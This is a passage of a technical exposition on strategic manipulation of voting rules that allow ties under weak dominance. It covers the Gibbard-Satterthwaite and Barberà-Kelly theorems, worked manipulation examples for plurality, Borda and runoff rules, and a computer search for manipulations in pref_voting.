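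One remedy is to add a condition that excludes such rules. Brandt and colleagues use non-imposition, which requires that every candidate be the sole winner in at least one profile, so it excludes any rule that always returns two or more candidates. But some unhelpful rules satisfy it. One example is the rule that, for any candidate x, elects x alone if every voter ranks x first, and otherwise returns all the candidates. A voter can turn the full set into {x} by misreporting only if x is not her true favourite, so {x} does not weakly dominate the full set for her. If x wins alone under sincere ballots, x is already her favourite, so she cannot gain by misreporting. The rule is therefore strategy-proof and satisfies non-imposition, but in a large electorate it would almost always return every candidate.

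Brandt shows that a rule that is strategy-proof for strict ballots stays strategy-proof if we make it less decisive by adding candidates to its ties in any way we like, provided that we leave every sole winner alone. Suppose a voter could manipulate the enlarged rule, so that the new outcome X weakly dominates the sincere outcome Y. In the same two profiles, the original rule returned a subset of X and a subset of Y. Every member of the first subset is at least as good as every member of the second, so the first weakly dominates the second unless both contain only the same single candidate. In that case X and Y would be equal, because we left sole winners alone, and X could not weakly dominate Y. The original rule was therefore open to manipulation too, which contradicts our assumption.

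Passing is therefore more impressive when a rule returns fewer candidates, and some rules that pass are much more selective than these examples. Brandt proposes looking for strategy-proof rules that are as selective as possible, meaning that no other strategy-proof rule always chooses from among their winners and sometimes returns fewer. Selectiveness alone is not enough, because a dictatorship trivially meets this criterion by always returning a single winner.

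## How does weak dominance relate to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is about resolute rules, so it settles the question of strategy-proofness only for rules that never return a tie. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured it in 1961. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently, in 1973 and 1975. For strict ballots it says the following:

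Suppose there are at least three candidates and a resolute rule assigns a winner to every possible profile. If every candidate wins in at least one profile and the rule is strategy-proof, then the rule is dictatorial, meaning that the same voter's first choice wins in every profile.

The theorem fails if we drop any of its conditions:

- **Three candidates.** With two candidates and an odd number of voters, majority rule is strategy-proof and has no dictator.
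- **Every candidate can win.** With candidates a, b and c, a rule could ignore c and hold a majority vote between a and b. (It is enough to assume that at least three candidates can win. The dictator then always gets her favourite among those who can.)
- **Every profile is possible.** Suppose the candidates stand in a line from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite on either side. With an odd number of voters, the rule that elects the median of their favourites is strategy-proof. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the median can only push the median further right by lying.
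- **Resoluteness.** The Pareto rule has no dictator when there are two or more voters, and it is strategy-proof under weak dominance.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of resoluteness. Brandt quotes several, including Kelly, who called it "unreasonable", and Gärdenfors, who called it "rather restrictive and unnatural".

### Strategy-proofness as monotonicity

One proof of the theorem replaces strategy-proofness with monotonicity, which is defined without reference to voters' gains. A resolute rule is monotonic if a winner x still wins after the ballots change, provided that every candidate who was below x on a ballot stays below x on that ballot. Candidates below x may change places with each other, and so may those above x.

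Borda violates this condition. In the nine-voter example, c wins if one of the voters with the ballot acbde casts acdeb instead. If she then switches back to acbde, b wins, even though the same three candidates are still below c on her ballot.

In *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness* (1977), Muller and Satterthwaite proved that a resolute rule defined for all profiles of strict ballots is strategy-proof exactly when it is monotonic. They called this monotonicity condition strong positive association. Many authors, including Klaus and Bochet in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, call it Maskin monotonicity after the economist Eric Maskin.

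Both directions have short proofs. First suppose the rule is strategy-proof and x wins. One voter changes her ballot from B to B′, keeping every candidate who was below x below x, and now a different candidate y wins. She must rank x above y on B, since otherwise a voter with the sincere ballot B could gain by casting B′. But then x is also above y on B′, so a voter with the sincere ballot B′ could gain by casting B. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so x must still win. If several voters change their ballots, we can apply the argument to one voter at a time.

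Now suppose the rule is monotonic, but a voter can change the winner from x to y, whom she prefers, by casting B′ instead of her sincere ballot B. A third ballot ranks y first and x second. If she moves from B′ to this ballot, no candidate rises above y, so y still wins. If she moves from B to it, no candidate rises above x, because only y is above x on the new ballot, and y was already above x on B. So x also wins, which is impossible because a resolute rule always picks a single winner.

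### From monotonicity to a dictator

Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a proof in five steps. The proof first shows that a candidate wins whenever everyone ranks her first. By assumption, each candidate *a* wins in some profile. By monotonicity, *a* still wins if we raise *a* to the top of every ballot and then rearrange the other candidates in any way.

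1. Start with a profile in which everyone ranks a first and b last, so that a wins. Raise b to the top of the first ballot one place at a time, then do the same on the second ballot, and so on. As long as b stays below a on the ballot that is changing, a keeps winning. When b passes a, the winner either stays a or becomes b, because no other candidate has moved relative to anyone. In the end, everyone ranks b first and b wins. So there is a voter, whom we can call n, on whose ballot the winner changes from a to b.

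2. Go back to the profile just before this change. The voters before n rank b first and a second, n ranks a first and b second, and the voters after n rank a first and b last. Now move a to the bottom of the ballots before n, and to the place just above b on the ballots after n. Candidate a still wins. If n swapped a and b, b would win, as in step 1, because moving a has put nobody above b. Without the swap, the winner is therefore a or b. If it were b, we could move a back to its old places and b would still win, but we know that a won there.

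3. Bring in a third candidate, c, and rearrange the ballots so that everyone ranks c above b. The ballots before n now end in c, b, a. The ballot of n begins with a, c, b, and the ballots after n end in c, a, b. Nobody has risen above a on any ballot, so a still wins.

4. Swap a and b on the ballots after n, so that these also end in c, b, a. The winner is now a or b. If it were b, then b would keep winning if everyone raised c to the top, because c is already above b on every ballot. But c has to win when everyone ranks c first. So a wins, although every voter except n ranks a last.

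5. We can turn this profile into any other profile in which n ranks a first, without raising anybody above a. So a wins whenever n ranks a first. The same argument gives each candidate a voter with this power. It has to be the same voter for all of them, since two such voters could otherwise rank different candidates first and both would win. This voter is the dictator.

Reny shows that almost the same steps prove Arrow's theorem, which is about collective rankings instead of winners. Suppose a method turns every profile into a collective ranking of three or more candidates, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair using only the voters' preferences between those two candidates. Then, by Arrow's theorem, the same voter's preferences determine the collective ranking for every profile.

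### What the theorem says about weak dominance

Weak dominance ranks single winners exactly as the voter does, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies unchanged to resolute rules, which always choose a single winner. The same is true of every other set extension that agrees with the voter's ranking of single winners, so choosing a more cautious extension doesn't avoid the theorem for these rules.

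The theorem does not cover rules that sometimes tie, and the first step of its proof shows why. Take the Pareto rule with three candidates and several voters who all cast the ballot acb, so that a wins alone. If the first voter switches to bac, the winners are {a, b}. They stay {a, b} as the other voters make the same switch one by one, until the last voter switches and b wins alone. The first voter adds b to the winners and the last voter removes a, but no single voter changes the winner from a to b, so the proof has no voter n who could be shown to be a dictator.

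### Why we can't just break the ties and apply the theorem

Breaking ties by a fixed order of the candidates, such as alphabetical order, turns any rule with ties into a resolute rule. If at least three candidates can win under this resolute rule and it has no dictator, then some voter can manipulate it, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It does not follow that she can manipulate the original rule.

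An example with two voters shows the mistake. The omninomination rule returns every candidate whom someone ranks first. Voter 1 has the ballot cab and voter 2 has bac, so the winners are {b, c}. If ties go to the first name in the alphabet, b is elected. If voter 1 casts acb instead, the winners are {a, b} and a is elected. She prefers a to b, so she has manipulated the resolute rule.

But she hasn't manipulated the omninomination rule in the sense of weak dominance. Neither the new set {a, b} nor {b, c} weakly dominates the other, because both contain b, which she ranks below a and c. Her only other option is to rank b first, which makes b the sole winner, and {b, c} weakly dominates {b}.

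Whether her lie pays depends entirely on the order that breaks the ties:

| Tie-breaking order | Winner if she is sincere | Winner if she casts acb | Effect on voter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | b | a | gain |
| acb | c | a | loss |
| bac | b | b | none |
| bca | b | b | none |
| cab | c | a | loss |
| cba | c | b | loss |

The lie helps her under one of the six tie-breaking orders and harms her under three, so if she doesn't know the order, lying could leave her worse off. The omninomination rule treats all candidates alike, so for any order we choose, we can rename the candidates in the example to get a profitable lie. The theorem is therefore useful for elections with a published tie-breaking order, but the manipulation it guarantees may be due only to the tie-breaking.

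With strict ballots, if breaking ties by a fixed order gives a strategy-proof resolute rule for every order, then the original rule is strategy-proof under weak dominance. The shortcut needs the converse, which is false. To prove the true direction, suppose a voter can manipulate the original rule with a lie that replaces Y with X, where X weakly dominates Y. She can then manipulate the resolute rule for at least one order. If X and Y have no candidate in common, she prefers every member of X to every member of Y, so any order will do. If they share a candidate z, then z is the worst member of X and the best member of Y. When X also contains a candidate above z, we put that candidate first in the order, and it wins only if she lies. When X contains only z, some member of Y is below z, and we put that candidate first, so that it wins if she is sincere and z wins if she lies.

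A tie-break that depends on the ballots need not create any opportunity for manipulation, but it can make the rule a dictatorship. Suppose voter 1's ballot breaks every tie under the omninomination rule. Her first choice is always among the winners, so it is always elected. The resulting rule is strategy-proof because it is a dictatorship.

### Rules that follow a collective preference

We must replace resoluteness with another condition to recover an impossibility result for rules that allow ties. In 1977, Barberà and Kelly independently used a condition on how a rule's choices from different sets of candidates relate to each other.

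So far, the rules have chosen from a fixed set of candidates. Suppose instead that a rule returns a nonempty set of winners for every agenda, where an agenda is any nonempty set of candidates who might stand. The usual method is to delete candidates outside the agenda from the ballots and apply the rule to what remains.

Such a rule is rationalizable if, for every profile, there is a single collective preference relation such that the winners in every agenda are exactly the candidates to whom no other candidate in that agenda is strictly preferred. Choices from pairs determine the strict part of this relation, because x is strictly preferred to y exactly when x wins alone from {x, y}.

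The relation is quasi-transitive if its strict part is transitive, meaning that whenever x is strictly preferred to y and y to z, x is strictly preferred to z. Ties need not be transitive. For example, suppose the Pareto rule is applied to the ballots abc and cab. Both voters prefer a to b, so a is strictly preferred to b. One voter ranks c last and the other ranks it first, so c ties with both a and b. This relation is quasi-transitive but not fully transitive, since full transitivity would require a and b to tie.

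Rationalizability is a strong condition. In the nine-voter example, plurality elects a from all five candidates, but c beats a by 5 to 4 when only those two stand. No relation is consistent with both choices, because if c is strictly preferred to a, then a should not win when c is also standing. Borda fails similarly because it elects b from the full set, while c beats b by 6 to 3. Every rule that decides pairs by majority fails. With the ballots abc, bca and cab, every candidate loses to another, so a rationalizing relation would leave no winner in {a, b, c}.

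### The Barberà-Kelly theorem

Barberà and Kelly found that rules of this kind are either trivial or open to manipulation. A version for strict ballots makes clear which rules count as trivial. Suppose there are at least three candidates and a rule meets these conditions:

- For every profile, a quasi-transitive relation rationalizes its choices from all agendas.
- From every pair of candidates, each of the two wins alone in at least one profile.
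- No voter can manipulate its choice from any pair under weak dominance.

Then there is a fixed, nonempty group S of voters such that the rule is the Pareto rule for S. A candidate in the agenda wins unless all voters in S prefer the same other candidate in the agenda to it. Voters outside S have no effect on the result.

If S has one member, she is a dictator. If S has several, each of them can always make her favourite one of the winners, however much everyone else dislikes that candidate. Brandt and colleagues call such a voter a nominator. If the rule is anonymous, S must contain every voter, so the rule is the ordinary Pareto rule.

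In Brandt and colleagues' summary of the theorem, no strategy-proof rule satisfies quasi-transitive rationalizability. This is too strong if read literally, because the Pareto rule has both properties. They themselves report Feldman's proof that the Pareto rule is strategy-proof, even with weak ballots.

The proof begins with pairs of alternatives {x, y}, from which a rule can return {x}, {x, y} or {y}. A voter who prefers x ranks these outcomes in that order under weak dominance, and a voter who prefers y ranks them in the opposite order, so any change of outcome is a gain or a loss for her. If a voter could change the outcome by changing her ballot while keeping x and y in the same order, either that change or its reversal would be a successful manipulation. The outcome therefore depends only on which voters prefer x to y. Similarly, a voter who switches from preferring y to preferring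 x can't move the outcome towards y, or else a voter who sincerely preferred y would gain by making the switch. Therefore, since x wins alone from the pair in some profile, x also wins alone whenever all voters prefer x to y.

We write x ≻ y if x wins alone from {x, y}, and call a group of voters decisive if x ≻ y for any two candidates x and y whenever the whole group prefers x to y. A group G is decisive if, for even one pair x and y, x ≻ y when all members of G and no other voters prefer x to y. To see why, let the members of G cast the ballot xyz and everyone else yzx. Then x ≻ y by assumption, and y ≻ z because all voters agree on it, so quasi-transitivity gives x ≻ z. Only the members of G prefer x to z, so the assumption also holds for that pair. If the members of G cast zxy instead, the same reasoning gives z ≻ y. Repeating these two steps extends the result to every pair.

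Next, if two groups G and H are decisive, so is the group of voters who belong to both. To see this, give the voters these ballots:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | xyz |
| In G only | zxy |
| In H only | yzx |
| In neither | zyx |

Everyone in G prefers x to y and everyone in H prefers y to z, so x ≻ y and y ≻ z, and therefore x ≻ z. Only the voters in both groups prefer x to z, so those voters together are decisive. At least one such voter must exist, because otherwise everyone would prefer z to x and z would be the only winner from that pair.

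Let S be the group of voters who belong to every decisive group. Since there are finitely many groups, and all voters together form a decisive one, S is decisive and nonempty. Suppose a member of S prefers x to y, but y ≻ x. Then the voters who prefer y to x got their way against everyone else, so they form a decisive group that does not include her, which contradicts the definition of S. So y ≻ x exactly when every member of S prefers y to x, which means the rule is the Pareto rule for S.

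The proof uses strategy-proofness only to show that the voters' preferences between x and y determine the choice from that pair, and that extra support never hurts an alternative. Majority rule meets both requirements on every pair, and nobody can manipulate it there. It is excluded because it violates quasi-transitivity when the ballots are abc, bca and cab. The theorem is therefore better evidence against rationalizability than against strategy-proof voting, as Kelly suspected. If we required full transitivity, Arrow's theorem would apply, and S would have to consist of a single dictator.

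### Weaker conditions and an open question

*Strategic voting under minimally binary group decision functions* (MacIntyre and Pattanaik, 1981) replaced quasi-transitive rationalizability with a weaker condition, minimal binariness, and still obtained an impossibility theorem. In this literature, a rule is binary if its choices from pairs determine its choices from larger agendas, and minimal binariness is a weaker requirement. Bandyopadhyay proved similar theorems in 1982 and 1983, one of them using quasi-binariness. But as Brandt and colleagues point out, these conditions are still very demanding, and most voting rules violate them. The theorems therefore apply to few of the rules that people actually propose.

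MacIntyre and Pattanaik also have a positive result, according to Brandt, who lists their article among those that showed the top cycle to be strategy-proof for strict ballots.

Barberà took a different approach in another 1977 paper, which showed that positively responsive rules can be manipulated under mild further assumptions. Roughly, a rule is positively responsive if any gain in support turns a tied winner into the sole winner. Such rules almost always return a single winner, so the result is close to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. According to Brandt and colleagues, the only commonly studied rules that are positively responsive are Borda and Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

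None of this settled Barberà's question of whether any non-rationalizable rule is immune to manipulation and always returns at least one winner. Kelly asked how far one could strengthen the ban on dictators for such rules before reaching another impossibility result. Banning nominators would be one way to strengthen it.

For strict ballots, an example had been in print since 1976. Brandt credits Gärdenfors with showing that the Condorcet rule, which returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and all candidates otherwise, is strategy-proof under weak dominance. The rule decides pairs by majority, so it is not rationalizable. With three or more voters it also has no nominator, because a candidate ranked first by all but one voter wins alone. However, it does nothing to narrow the choice when there is no Condorcet winner. According to Brandt, every rule satisfying set-monotonicity, a version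 of monotonicity for sets of winners, is strategy-proof for strict ballots, and some of these rules are much more selective than the Condorcet rule.

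## Which familiar voting rules can be manipulated in this sense?

Plurality and Borda both fail the weak-dominance test, as examples with only a few voters show. All ballots here are strict until the discussion of software.

### A plurality example that needs a tie

Take four voters and three candidates. One voter has the ballot abc, and the first choices of the other three are b, c and c. Her favourite has no chance, so she considers voting for b:

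| Her ballot | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc (sincere) | 1 | 1 | 2 | c |
| bac | 0 | 2 | 2 | b, c |

The voter ranks b above c, so {b, c} weakly dominates {c} and her lie is a manipulation. She gains if the tie-break picks b and loses nothing if it picks c.

This example depends on the tie. Under plurality, a single voter can never change the outcome from one sole winner x to another sole winner y whom she prefers. Her sincere vote doesn't go to x, so she can't reduce x's total, and she can add at most one vote to y's. Since x leads by at least one vote, y can at most tie. A test that compares only sole winners therefore does not detect this manipulation.

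The same reasoning covers any scoring rule under which a lie can narrow the gap between x and a preferred candidate y by at most one point. One such rule is negative plurality, which gives a point to every candidate except the voter's last choice and so elects whoever has the fewest last places. Borda with three candidates is another, because a sincere ballot gives y at least one point more than x, and no ballot can give y more than two points more. With four or more candidates, a Borda voter can narrow the gap by two points or more, which can replace one sole winner with another. In the nine-voter example, a voter did this by moving b from third place to last.

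### A Borda example with two voters

Under Borda, two voters are enough. Their ballots are abc and bac, and the first voter considers exchanging b and c:

| First voter's ballot | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc (sincere) | 3 | 3 | 0 | a, b |
| acb | 3 | 2 | 1 | a |

By lying, the voter turns a tie between her first choice, a, and her second choice, b, into a win for a alone, and {a} weakly dominates {a, b}. She already gives a as many points as she can, so she breaks the tie by giving b fewer.

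We can extend such examples to larger electorates by adding pairs of ballots that cancel out. Under Borda, a ballot and its reverse together give every candidate m − 1 points, so adding both leaves the differences between totals unchanged. The textbook section *Manipulability and the Borda Count* uses this method to extend an example with four candidates and three voters to larger odd numbers of voters.

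Under weak dominance, three candidates are also enough when the number of voters is odd. With the ballots cab, cab and bac, c gets 4 points, a gets 3 and b gets 2. If the last voter casts abc instead, a and c tie at 4 points, and she prefers a to c. Adding cancelling pairs of ballots to the two examples shows that some voter can manipulate three-candidate Borda for any number of voters from two up.

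### Copeland, runoffs and other rules

Brandt states that most well-known voting rules fail the weak-dominance test even when all ballots are strict, and names plurality, Borda, Copeland, Slater and plurality with runoff. He cites Theorem 2.2.2 in Taylor's 2005 book *Social Choice and the Mathematics of Manipulation*, the usual reference for a longer list.

Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats by majority and half a point for each rival it ties with. The two-voter Borda example also shows that Copeland's rule can be manipulated. When both voters are sincere, a and b tie with each other and both beat c, so they have 1.5 points each. If the first voter casts acb instead, b only ties with c and drops to 1 point, while a keeps 1.5 and wins alone.

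Slater's rule also starts from majority comparisons. It finds the rankings of all candidates that contradict the fewest of these comparisons, and elects the candidates at the top of those rankings.

Plurality with runoff holds a second round between the two candidates with the most first places. Here a voter may do best by abandoning her favourite. Suppose five voters have these ballots:

| 2 voters | 2 voters | 1 voter |
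|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| b | c | a |
| c | a | b |

The first-place counts are 2 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c. The runoff is between a and b, and a wins it by 3 to 2. If one of the two voters with the ballot bca casts cba instead, the counts become 2 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c, so c meets a in the runoff and wins by 3 to 2. That voter prefers c to a, and both outcomes have a single winner, so this is a manipulation even under the test that compares only sole winners.

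The example also shows that the Hare system, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, can be manipulated. With sincere ballots, c is eliminated first; after the lie, b is eliminated first. *Manipulability and the Borda Count* lists both runoff systems as manipulable.

Brandt reports that voters can also manipulate two more elaborate rules, the tournament equilibrium set and the related minimal extending set. Schwartz introduced the tournament equilibrium set, a Condorcet extension, in 1990. It was conjectured to have two properties that together would make it strategy-proof under weak dominance. The conjecture remained open for almost 20 years, and a counterexample appeared in 2013.

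### Exactly how many voters and candidates does it take?

A theorem that a rule "can be manipulated" often means only that an example exists for some number of voters and candidates. Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025) determine which numbers of voters and candidates allow manipulation under Borda, plurality and negative plurality in *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, a revised and retitled version of their paper on positional rules. They do so both for a voter who knows all the other ballots and for one who knows only which candidates would win if she voted sincerely.

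With two candidates, all three rules amount to majority voting, which nobody can manipulate. For m ≥ 3 candidates and at least two voters, the results are as follows, where "yes" means that some voter can manipulate the rule in at least one situation:

| Rule | Candidates | Voters | Knows all other ballots | Knows only the sincere winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3 or more | 2 or more | yes | yes |
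| Plurality | 3 or more | 2 or 3 | no | no |
| Plurality | 3 or more | 4 or more | yes | yes |
| Negative plurality | 3 | 4, 7, 10, … | yes | no |
| Negative plurality | 3 | any other number | yes | yes |
| Negative plurality | m ≥ 4 | at most m − 2 | no | no |
| Negative plurality | m ≥ 4 | m − 1 or more | yes | no |

Plurality cannot be manipulated with two or three voters. If a voter's favourite is among the winners when she votes sincerely, the only better outcome is for that favourite to win alone, and she cannot bring this about by voting for someone else. So she can manipulate only when her favourite loses. With two voters, her favourite always wins or ties. With three, it loses only if the other two voters agree on another candidate, who then wins however she votes.

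With four or more voters, manipulation becomes possible. Suppose a has only the manipulator's vote. If the number of voters n is even, let b have n/2 − 1 votes and c have n/2. By switching her vote to b, she creates a tie between b and c. If n is odd, let b and c have (n − 1)/2 votes each. Switching to b then makes b the sole winner.

Negative plurality cannot be manipulated in this sense when there are at least two more candidates than voters. At least two candidates then have no last places, and these are the winners. If a voter changes her last choice from z to z′, she may remove z′ from the winning set, add z, or both. If z is added, the new set contains the candidate she likes least and cannot dominate the old one. Otherwise, the new set is either unchanged or a proper subset of the old one with at least two members, and weak dominance never ranks a set against such a subset.

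This no longer holds with one more voter. Suppose there are four candidates and three voters, who rank c, d and d last, so a and b win. If a voter with the ballot abcd moves b to the bottom, the last places become b, c and d, and a wins alone.

### What if the voter knows only who would win?

Berzi and colleagues assume that a voter knows which set of candidates would win if she voted sincerely, as she might from an accurate poll, but does not fully know the other ballots. She considers possible every combination of other ballots that would produce this set. A lie counts as manipulation only if it never leads to a worse or incomparable set in these cases and leads to a better one in at least one of them.

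This is a much stricter requirement on the lie, so any rule that can be manipulated under it can also be manipulated by a fully informed voter. Plurality can still be manipulated. Suppose a voter with the ballot abc hears that c will win alone. If she votes for b instead of a, c keeps all its votes and b gains one, so the outcome is either still {c} or becomes {b, c}. The lie never hurts her and sometimes helps, so she doesn't need to know how close b is to c.

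Berzi and colleagues turn this example into a general argument with two conditions on a voting rule. Both conditions concern a profile in which z is the only winner and a voter ranks x immediately above y, and y above z. The voter then swaps x and y.

- **Up-monotonicity:** after any such exchange, nobody except y and z can be among the winners.
- **Up-sensitivity:** in at least one profile, such an exchange makes y a winner, either alone or tied.

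If a rule meets both conditions, a voter who knows only the sincere winner can manipulate it. Suppose the voter given by up-sensitivity knows only that z will win alone if she votes sincerely. By up-monotonicity, making the exchange given by up-sensitivity always leads to {z}, {y, z} or {y}. The first is no change, and the other two are improvements because she prefers y to z. By up-sensitivity, an improvement happens in at least one case she considers possible, so the exchange is a manipulation.

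Every scoring rule is up-monotonic. The exchange does not change z's points and can raise only y's, so every other candidate stays behind z.

Up-sensitivity takes more work, but a single profile with four voters covers a large class of rules. Let first, second and third places be worth w₁, w₂ and w₃ points, with w₁ > w₂ ≥ w₃. The ballots are abc, bac, bca and cab, and the last voter considers casting acb:

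| Candidate | Points if the last voter casts cab | Points if she casts acb |
|---|---|---|
| a | w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ | 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃ |
| b | 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃ | 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃ |
| c | w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ | 2w₂ + 2w₃ |

With sincere ballots, b leads a by w₁ − w₂ and c by w₁ − w₃, so b wins alone. After the lie, a ties with b. The last voter prefers a to b, so she has gained. If there are more candidates, we can put them below these three on every ballot. We can also add voters two at a time, one with the ballot abc and one with bac, because this gives a and b equal extra points and does not help c catch up.

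Berzi and colleagues give a similar profile for odd numbers of voters from seven up, and treat the case of five voters separately. Therefore, with at least three candidates and at least four voters, a voter who knows only the sincere winners can manipulate every unanimous scoring rule. A rule is unanimous if a candidate whom all voters rank first always wins alone. For scoring rules, this means a first place is worth more than a second. Reijngoud and Endriss proved a similar theorem in 2012 for scoring rules with a fixed tie-breaking order, but neither theorem follows directly from the other.

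Borda is unanimous, and it can also be manipulated with two or three voters. The three-voter example with the ballots cab, cab and bac shows that it is up-sensitive there. In the two-voter example with abc and bac, suppose the first voter knows only that a and b would tie for first. Casting acb instead could hurt her only by helping c too much. Her sincere ballot gives b one point more than c, and the other voter cannot rank b and c in the same place, so b's lead over c cannot be exactly one point. Since c is behind b, the lead must be at least two points. Exchanging b and c on her ballot reduces it by two, so c can at most draw level with b, and both end up behind a.

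These results count against plurality and Borda, since the voter needs very little information and her lie carries no risk if the other ballots stay fixed after the poll. If other voters hear the same poll and also change their ballots, the announced winners may no longer be the outcome she would get by voting sincerely, and lying could leave her worse off.

### Why limited information protects negative plurality

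Negative plurality is not unanimous when there are three or more candidates, because first and second places are worth the same. So the general theorem does not cover it, and a lack of information can affect whether voters can manipulate it.

In the earlier example with four candidates, the three voters' last places go to c, d and d. A voter with the ballot abcd gained by moving b to the bottom, but only because another voter also ranked d last. If she knows only that a and b would win, the other two voters might both have ranked c last. Her lie would then leave d with no last places and make the winners {a, d}. This would replace b with her least preferred candidate, so she cannot be sure that the lie is safe.

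With three candidates, if those with the fewest last places win, whether a voter can lie safely depends on the exact number of voters. Suppose a voter with the ballot abc knows that a and b would tie. Each then has L last places, and c has more. Moving b to the bottom of her ballot gives b one more last place and c one fewer. If c had at least L + 2, a now wins alone. If c had exactly L + 1, the result is {a, c}, which is not an improvement on {a, b}. This second case requires 3L + 1 voters in total, so she cannot lie safely with 1,000 voters, but with 1,001 or 1,002 the lie always makes a the only winner.

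For four or more candidates, the protection holds for every number of voters, but partly because weak dominance leaves some sets unranked. Suppose a voter with the ballot abcd knows that everyone except d would win. If all the other voters rank d last, moving c to the bottom changes the outcome from {a, b, c} to {a, b}. Most people would welcome this change, but weak dominance does not rank the two sets. The lie therefore doesn't count as a manipulation, which requires the outcomes to be comparable in every case. With three candidates, the same move leaves a single winner, which weak dominance can compare with the old set.

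Berzi and colleagues confirm that the choice of set extension matters. Under Fishburn's extension, which does rank {a, b} above {a, b, c}, a voter who knows only the winners can manipulate negative plurality whenever the number of voters minus one is not a multiple of the number of candidates. With four candidates, this means every electorate except those with 5, 9, 13 and so on voters. Limited information therefore protects negative plurality when voters compare sets as cautiously as under weak dominance, but this protection can fail under Fishburn's extension.

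### Searching for manipulations by computer

For a particular profile, we can find out whether anyone can manipulate a rule by trying every possible lie. Holliday and Pacuit (2025) do this in *Source code for pref_voting.strategic_axioms*, part of the voting software pref_voting. The search has four steps:

1. Compute the winners for the given profile, treating all its ballots as sincere.
2. Pick one ballot of each distinct type. Voters with identical ballots have the same options, so checking one of them is enough.
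3. Replace this ballot with every other possible ranking in turn, keeping the rest of the profile fixed, and compute the new winners each time.
4. Compare the new winners with the old ones according to the original ballot, using whichever set comparison the user has chosen.

One function stops at the first successful lie, and another lists all of them. In the plurality example, the four ballots are abc, bac, cab and cba. There are 4 types of ballot with 5 possible lies each, so the search tries 20 lies, of which 4 succeed under weak dominance. The voter with the ballot abc can cast bac or bca, and the voter with the ballot bac can cast abc or acb.

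The choice of comparison matters because weak dominance is not the default in pref_voting. Its documentation gives the default as "single-winner", which counts only changes from one sole winner to another. With this setting, the code reports no violation if the sincere outcome is a tie, and it ignores any lie that leads to a tie. A user who tests plurality this way will therefore never find a violation in a profile of strict ballots.

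The search is simple but becomes expensive as the number of candidates grows. A strict ballot over m candidates can take m! forms. If voters may rank candidates as tied, the code tries weak rankings as lies too, and there are many more of those:

| Candidates | Possible strict ballots | Possible weak ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 |
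| 10 | 3,628,800 | 102,247,563 |

Checking a profile with ten candidates and 100 different strict ballots can require almost 363 million elections. For some rules, most of this work is unnecessary. Under plurality, for example, only the first place on a ballot matters, so with ten candidates each voter has nine lies worth trying. But the code works with any voting rule and does not use such shortcuts.

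A search that finds a manipulation proves by example that the rule can be manipulated, but a search that finds none rules out manipulation only at the profile it checked. To establish that a rule is strategy-proof for five voters and five candidates, we would have to search every profile of that size, and there are 225,150,024 of them even if we ignore which voter casts which ballot. The result still wouldn't cover six voters, so a general guarantee requires a proof.

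Real ballots often leave some candidates out. *Source code for pref_voting.rankings* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) handles this by defining "extended" preferences, which place unranked candidates below all ranked ones and tie them with each other. The search uses these preferences for profiles that allow ties. If the candidates are a, b, c and d, and a voter lists only a and then b, the code treats c and d as tied for last place. Changing the winning set from {c} to {b} then counts as a gain for her, but changing it from {d} to {c} does not.

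This convention is reasonable, but it can cause errors if the voter does have a preference between the candidates she left out. If she prefers c to d, the search misses her gain when the winner changes from d to c. If she prefers d to c, the search wrongly counts a change from {c, d} to {b, c} as a manipulation under weak dominance, even though neither set dominates the other in her true ranking.

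## Which rules resist manipulation, and why?

When voters submit strict rankings, several rules that treat all voters and all candidates alike pass the weak-dominance test. The easiest to check is the omninomination rule, which returns every candidate that at least one voter ranks first.

If a voter whose true favourite is t votes sincerely, t is among the winners. A new set can weakly dominate this outcome only if she likes all its members at least as much as t, so it would have to be {t}. But t wins alone only if every ballot has t in first place. All the other voters must then rank t first, so her sincere ballot would also have made t the sole winner, and she gains nothing by lying.

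This proof uses only the facts that every voter's first choice is always among the winners and that a candidate whom everyone ranks first wins alone. It therefore also covers the Pareto rule, where both facts hold because the voters cannot unanimously prefer another candidate to someone's first choice.

The first fact implies that every voter is a nominator, someone whose favourite always wins or ties. Condorcet extensions have no nominators when there are three or more voters, so the proof for them has to be different.

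### Set-monotonicity

Brandt proves a more general result using a condition called set-monotonicity. Suppose a voter ranks a losing candidate y directly above x, then swaps them. A rule is set-monotonic if such a swap never changes the winning set, whether or not x is a winner.

We can combine many swaps into one larger change. Suppose a voter replaces ballot B with ballot B′, and every candidate ranked below a winner on B is still below that winner on B′. Under a set-monotonic rule, the winning set stays the same.

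To see why, suppose B and B′ differ. Then some candidate y is directly above some candidate x on B but below x on B′. Candidate y cannot be a winner, because x does not stay below y. Swapping the two on B moves a loser down, which leaves the winners unchanged and brings the ballot one step closer to B′. We can repeat this until we reach B′.

For resolute rules, set-monotonicity is the same as the monotonicity condition in Muller and Satterthwaite's theorem. Brandt's result extends one direction of that theorem to rules with ties.

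### Why set-monotonic rules are strategy-proof

Suppose a voter's sincere ballot B leads to the winning set Y, a false ballot B′ leads to X, and X weakly dominates Y. Let m be her least favorite member of X. We divide the candidates into an upper group of m and everyone above m on B, and a lower group of everyone below m.

Every member of X belongs to the upper group. Since X weakly dominates Y, no member of Y is above m, so Y contains only candidates from the lower group and possibly m.

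We can build an intermediate ballot with the upper group on top, in the order of the false ballot B′, followed by the lower group in the order of the sincere ballot B.

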